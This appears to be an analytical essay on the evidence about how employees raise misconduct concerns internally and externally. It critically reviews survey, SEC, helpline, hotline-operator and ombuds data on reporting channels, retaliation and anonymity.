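In 2011 the Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, surveyed employees at US companies and received more than 4,000 responses. Only about one in six had reported misconduct to a regulator or anyone else outside the company, and 84% of those had tried the company's own procedures first, according to Davis Polk's *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct* (2012). Only 2% had gone outside without ever telling their employer. In 2012 the centre surveyed 2,100 employees of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States. Only 1% had reported outside first, but 17% went outside later, generally because the company's response had disappointed them.

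Employees stayed silent much more often than they reported misconduct outside the organisation. In the 2011 survey, more than a third of the employees who had seen misconduct told nobody, mainly because they thought nothing would change. The surveys are old, though, and most of the misconduct concerned the workplace environment. An engineer who thinks a product is dangerous might behave differently.

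Public employees in Australia show a similar pattern. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) cites research that found 97% of their whistleblowing started internally and 90% never left the organisation.

The SEC's figures cover a much narrower group, people who received a reward because their information led to a successful case. In the 2021 fiscal year, about 60% of them were current or former insiders at the organisation they reported, according to Jackson Lewis, a law firm. Over 75% of those insiders had raised the problem internally or knew that the company already knew about it. The often-quoted figure of three-quarters applies only to insiders, and some of them may never have reported anything internally themselves. The insiders it counts made up about 45% of all recipients. Many of the others were outsiders, who had no internal channel to use.

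Insiders who won SEC whistleblower awards were more likely in 2021 than before to have skipped internal reporting, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022). The Supreme Court's 2018 Digital Realty ruling, which limited Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation to people who report to the SEC, might have contributed. But the SEC gave awards to only 108 people in 2021, about 65 of them insiders, so a few people could have shifted the share.

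Newer data are hard to find. The SEC had published the share every year since fiscal 2014 but omitted it from its 2022 report without explanation, as Platt (2023) pointed out in *Going Dark(er)*. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) does not give it either. The agency can still increase a reward for someone who used an internal reporting system, so it presumably still asks whistleblowers whether they did. The number of tips is no substitute, because two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025.

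### What happened to 868 British workers

Surveys like these rarely follow one concern from person to person. Records from Public Concern at Work, the British charity now called Protect, made this possible because advisers on its free advice line wrote down whom each worker had told and what had happened since. Researchers from the charity and the University of Greenwich took 1,000 cases from August 2009 to December 2010 and coded up to four attempts to raise each concern. Vandekerckhove and Phillips based their paper on the 868 cases that remained after excluding 132 in which the caller had not yet told anyone.

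| Attempt | People | Inside the organisation | Outside it | To a union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 89.6% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Second | 484 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Third | 142 | 59.9% | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5% |

When they first raised their concern, 52% of the callers told their line manager and 22% went to higher management. On the second attempt, 14% told their line manager and 33% went higher, while a larger share than before used regulators, hotlines and compliance offices. Vandekerckhove and Phillips think people look for a more independent listener each time. Ed Pierson did much the same at Boeing.

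Vandekerckhove and Phillips also write that people generally make two or even three internal attempts before going outside, but their own data suggest fewer. In the 93 cases that ended with a regulator, 18 people had gone straight there and 39 had told just one manager first. Many callers never rang back, though, so some probably made further attempts that the advisers never heard about.

The most common response was that nothing happened. The next table gives the share of callers who said the wrongdoing had stopped or that they trusted the investigation.

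| Who heard the concern | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% of 349 | 14% of 50 |
| Higher management | 20% of 153 | 13% of 113 |
| Specialist channel, such as a hotline or compliance office | 38% of 21 | 31% of 26 |
| Formal grievance procedure | 8% of 26 | 13% of 23 |
| Regulator | 53% of 19 | 59% of 32 |
| Other outside body, such as a professional association | 64% of 14 | 53% of 32 |
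| Everyone, including groups not listed | 16% of 639 | 25% of 288 |

Vandekerckhove and Phillips conclude that regulators are much more effective than managers, but the callers' answers may simply reflect more faith in a regulator than in their boss. Nearly all the favourable answers about regulators came from people who trusted an investigation that was still going on. Across the first three attempts, callers described 69 approaches to a regulator and said that the wrongdoing had stopped after only two.

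The specialist channels did better than managers, though the numbers are small. They did worse than regulators, and callers did not trust at least half of the investigations the channels started. Grievance procedures did badly. They are meant for personal complaints, and the employee is expected to prove the case, but someone reporting a danger is a witness.

### Retaliation at each attempt

In 331 of the 868 cases, the advisers' notes mention how managers treated the caller after the first attempt. Managers had dismissed 29% of these callers. The figure rose to 37% after a second attempt and 44% after a third. Formal punishment short of dismissal, such as suspension or demotion, also rose, from 31% to 37% and then 39%.

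These percentages leave out everyone who did not mention a response from management, and most of those people had probably kept their jobs. If all of them had, the share of callers dismissed still rose with each attempt, from about 11% after the first to 16% after the second and 18% after the third. *Whistleblowing*, an earlier report on the same 1,000 cases by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, counted responses somewhat differently. In its figures, dismissals also rose, from 24% to 29% to 32% of those who reported a response.

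The second attempt may not be the cause of the dismissal. Employers who ignore a serious concern may also be more likely to punish people for raising it, and their employees have the most reason to try again. Some callers may have tried again because they had already lost their jobs.

Seniority offered little protection. Among callers whose managers had responded to their first attempt to raise a concern, 35% of those who were managers themselves lost their jobs, compared with 23% of unskilled workers. Peiter Zatko and Attaullah Baig, who both ran security teams, would not have been unusual in this group.

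Like other helpline figures, these leave out most people whose managers fixed the problem. Nearly a third of the callers worked in health or social care and only 1.2% in science or technology. The researchers could not check whether the callers were right. They knew the final outcome in only 62 cases, and in half of those the wrongdoing had stopped. The study is therefore better evidence of the order in which people try channels than of how often those channels fail.

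### More reports, fewer lawsuits

Companies' own records avoid this problem because they include concerns that went no further. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. NAVEX, the largest provider of internal reporting systems, supplied the data but not the text of the reports. Stubben and Welch judged how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, how much information they contained and how often managers reviewed them.

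Companies with more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they did face them. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures for lawsuits from an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. When companies' use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between companies, the more active ones had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. If the less active company paid $10 million in settlements over that period, the more active one would pay about $8 million.

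A plausible explanation is that managers hear about problems early and fix them before anyone sues. Differences in the amount of wrongdoing between companies are a likely source of error, but they would hide such an effect rather than create it, because more wrongdoing should lead to both more reports and more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that more reports went with fewer lawsuits.

But good management could produce both results even if the hotline had no effect. Employees whose managers treat them fairly and take complaints seriously will be more willing to report problems and will have fewer reasons to sue. The active companies in the study were older and more profitable, and companies with weak corporate governance tended to use their systems less. Stubben and Welch adjusted for differences they could measure, but a company's accounts don't show how fairly its managers treat people.

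Cause and effect could also run the other way. Stubben and Welch note that executives may see an internal reporting system as a liability, because lawyers can demand its records in a lawsuit. A company that expects many lawsuits might therefore do little to promote its hotline. A more convincing test would be to promote the hotline at randomly chosen sites of many companies and compare later outcomes there with those at the other sites.

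The study gives some support to Boeing's view that its rise in Speak Up reports is a good sign, but an average across 1,000 companies cannot explain a jump at one company after an accident. The reports in the study were also mainly about personnel matters, with about 55% concerning subjects such as harassment and discrimination and only 8% concerning workplace safety. An employer can often prevent a discrimination lawsuit by dealing with a bad manager early, which is different from deciding whether a design is safe.

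The 2018 version also found no link between active use of a hotline and the number of external reports to regulators. Welch (2020) nevertheless warned in *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting*, an article on NAVEX's own website, that employees report externally when an internal system is missing or underused. His own data did not confirm this, though it is a reasonable expectation.

### What hotline operators' figures show

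NAVEX also publishes the largest current set of figures, in its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). In 2025 the 4,052 organisations in its database employed about 77 million people and received 2.37 million reports. NAVEX calculated each benchmark measure for every organisation and then took the median.

| Measure | Median organisation, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
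| Reports made anonymously | 55% |
| Reports upheld, fully or in part | 44% |
| Named reports upheld | 50% |
| Anonymous reports upheld | 34% |
| Anonymous reporters who returned to the system | 31% |
| Days to close a case | 28 |

Safecall (2026), another hotline operator, reports a similar level of anonymity, at 56% of all its cases.

NAVEX sells reporting systems and case-management software, so it benefits if companies believe these systems work. It describes the record number of reports in 2025 as a sign of strong reporting systems, though the rise, like Boeing's, could have other causes. Its database contains only organisations that use its products and received at least ten reports that year. The companies themselves decided which reports to uphold.

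The 44% also leaves out reports that the company closed for lack of information. Suppose a company receives 100 reports, closes 40 because they are too vague, upholds 26 and rejects 34. NAVEX would calculate a rate of 43% (26 out of 60), although the company upheld only 26% of the reports it received.

The time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. NAVEX suggests that heavier workloads and more complicated cases may be responsible. Better record-keeping could also account for part of the apparent slowdown, because companies sometimes mark a case as closed on the day they pass it to another department, where the investigation continues. Such same-day closures jumped in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

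Reports about product quality and safety, the category closest to the warnings at Boeing and GSK, made up 0.69% of the total, or roughly 16,000 reports. Companies upheld 69% of those they could decide, well above the usual rate, and the median closing time was 36 days. The rate may be high because investigators can easily check many of these reports, for instance by measuring a part. It is weak evidence about disputes in which everyone accepts the measurements but disagrees about the risk.

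Companies upheld only 16% of complaints about retaliation, the lowest rate for any category. Retaliation is hard to prove, because the investigator has to establish why a manager acted. Companies also have more reason to reject these complaints than any other kind, since upholding one could help the employee win a lawsuit.

Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested the hotlines of 250 companies for *Paper Versus Practice* (2020) rather than relying on an operator's data. At one in five he met an obstacle such as a disconnected telephone line, an email address that did not work or a link to the wrong website, according to ProMarket. Most companies responded promptly once he got a report through, though a prompt response is only the start of an investigation.

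### What anonymity costs

Anonymity protects people by keeping a vindictive manager from learning who made the report. Davis Polk noted that 63% of respondents in the 2011 survey saw the option of reporting anonymously as an advantage. Yet most of those who reported something told their supervisor first, in person. Someone who later switches to an anonymous hotline may already have revealed their identity. Only 12 of the 66 British cases that ended with a specialist channel had started there, and Vandekerckhove and Phillips advise investigators to assume that others will know who made the report.

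Anonymity makes it harder for an investigator to get more information. Suppose a technician reports anonymously that "the new batch of valves is cracking". The investigator has to ask which batch, who inspected it and where the cracked valves are now. A named reporter could answer in one telephone call, but for an anonymous one the investigator has to post the questions in the reporting system and wait for the technician to log in again. At the median organisation, fewer than a third of anonymous reporters ever do. If the technician doesn't, the investigator can search every batch or close the case for lack of information.

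This probably explains part of why companies uphold 50% of named reports but only 34% of anonymous ones. The two groups also report different things. In 2025, 18% of reports about product quality and safety were anonymous, compared with 43% of those about rude or disrespectful behaviour, which companies uphold less often. Investigators may also find it easier to believe someone they have met. A company that ignored anonymous reports would still miss many true ones.

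Companies can make anonymous reports easier to follow up by telling reporters when to check back and by asking specific questions as soon as a report arrives. A reporter can help by including batch numbers, dates and document names in the first message, though these details could reveal who they are.

### Ombuds offices

An ombudsperson offers a way around this dilemma, because the technician can explain the problem face to face to someone who will keep their name confidential and can immediately ask questions about the batch. The ombudsperson might then tell the head of quality about the cracks without saying who found them, but cannot stop the valves from shipping.

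Under the ombuds profession's standards, telling an ombudsperson something in confidence does not count as notifying the organisation. An employee who reports a danger this way may therefore be wrong to believe that the company officially knows about it. An employee who wants, or may later need, proof that the company received the warning also has to use a formal channel.

Ombuds offices are hard to study because their work is confidential. An ombudsperson keeps no records for the organisation that identify visitors, so researchers cannot trace a concern from the first conversation to a changed design. The British researchers could partly do this with their callers, but they did not count ombuds offices separately from other internal channels. NAVEX does not either, since it sorts reports into hotline, web and other. An office can count its visitors and ask whether they were satisfied, but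 neither figure shows whether their concerns led to any change.

Boeing's yearly survey of the FAA's representatives, who have their own ombudsperson, comes closer to measuring a result, but it covers pressure on the representatives, not whether anyone has resolved the technical concerns behind that pressure.

Ombuds offices probably do better with conflicts between people than with technical disputes. Two engineers can settle a quarrel over credit for a design with any agreement they both accept, but if they disagree about whether the design will fail, they could reach an agreement and both be wrong. To find out whether an ombuds office helps with technical disputes, a company would need to record, without names, how many technical concerns the office took to someone with the power to act, how many led to a new test or a reasoned decision, and how long that took.
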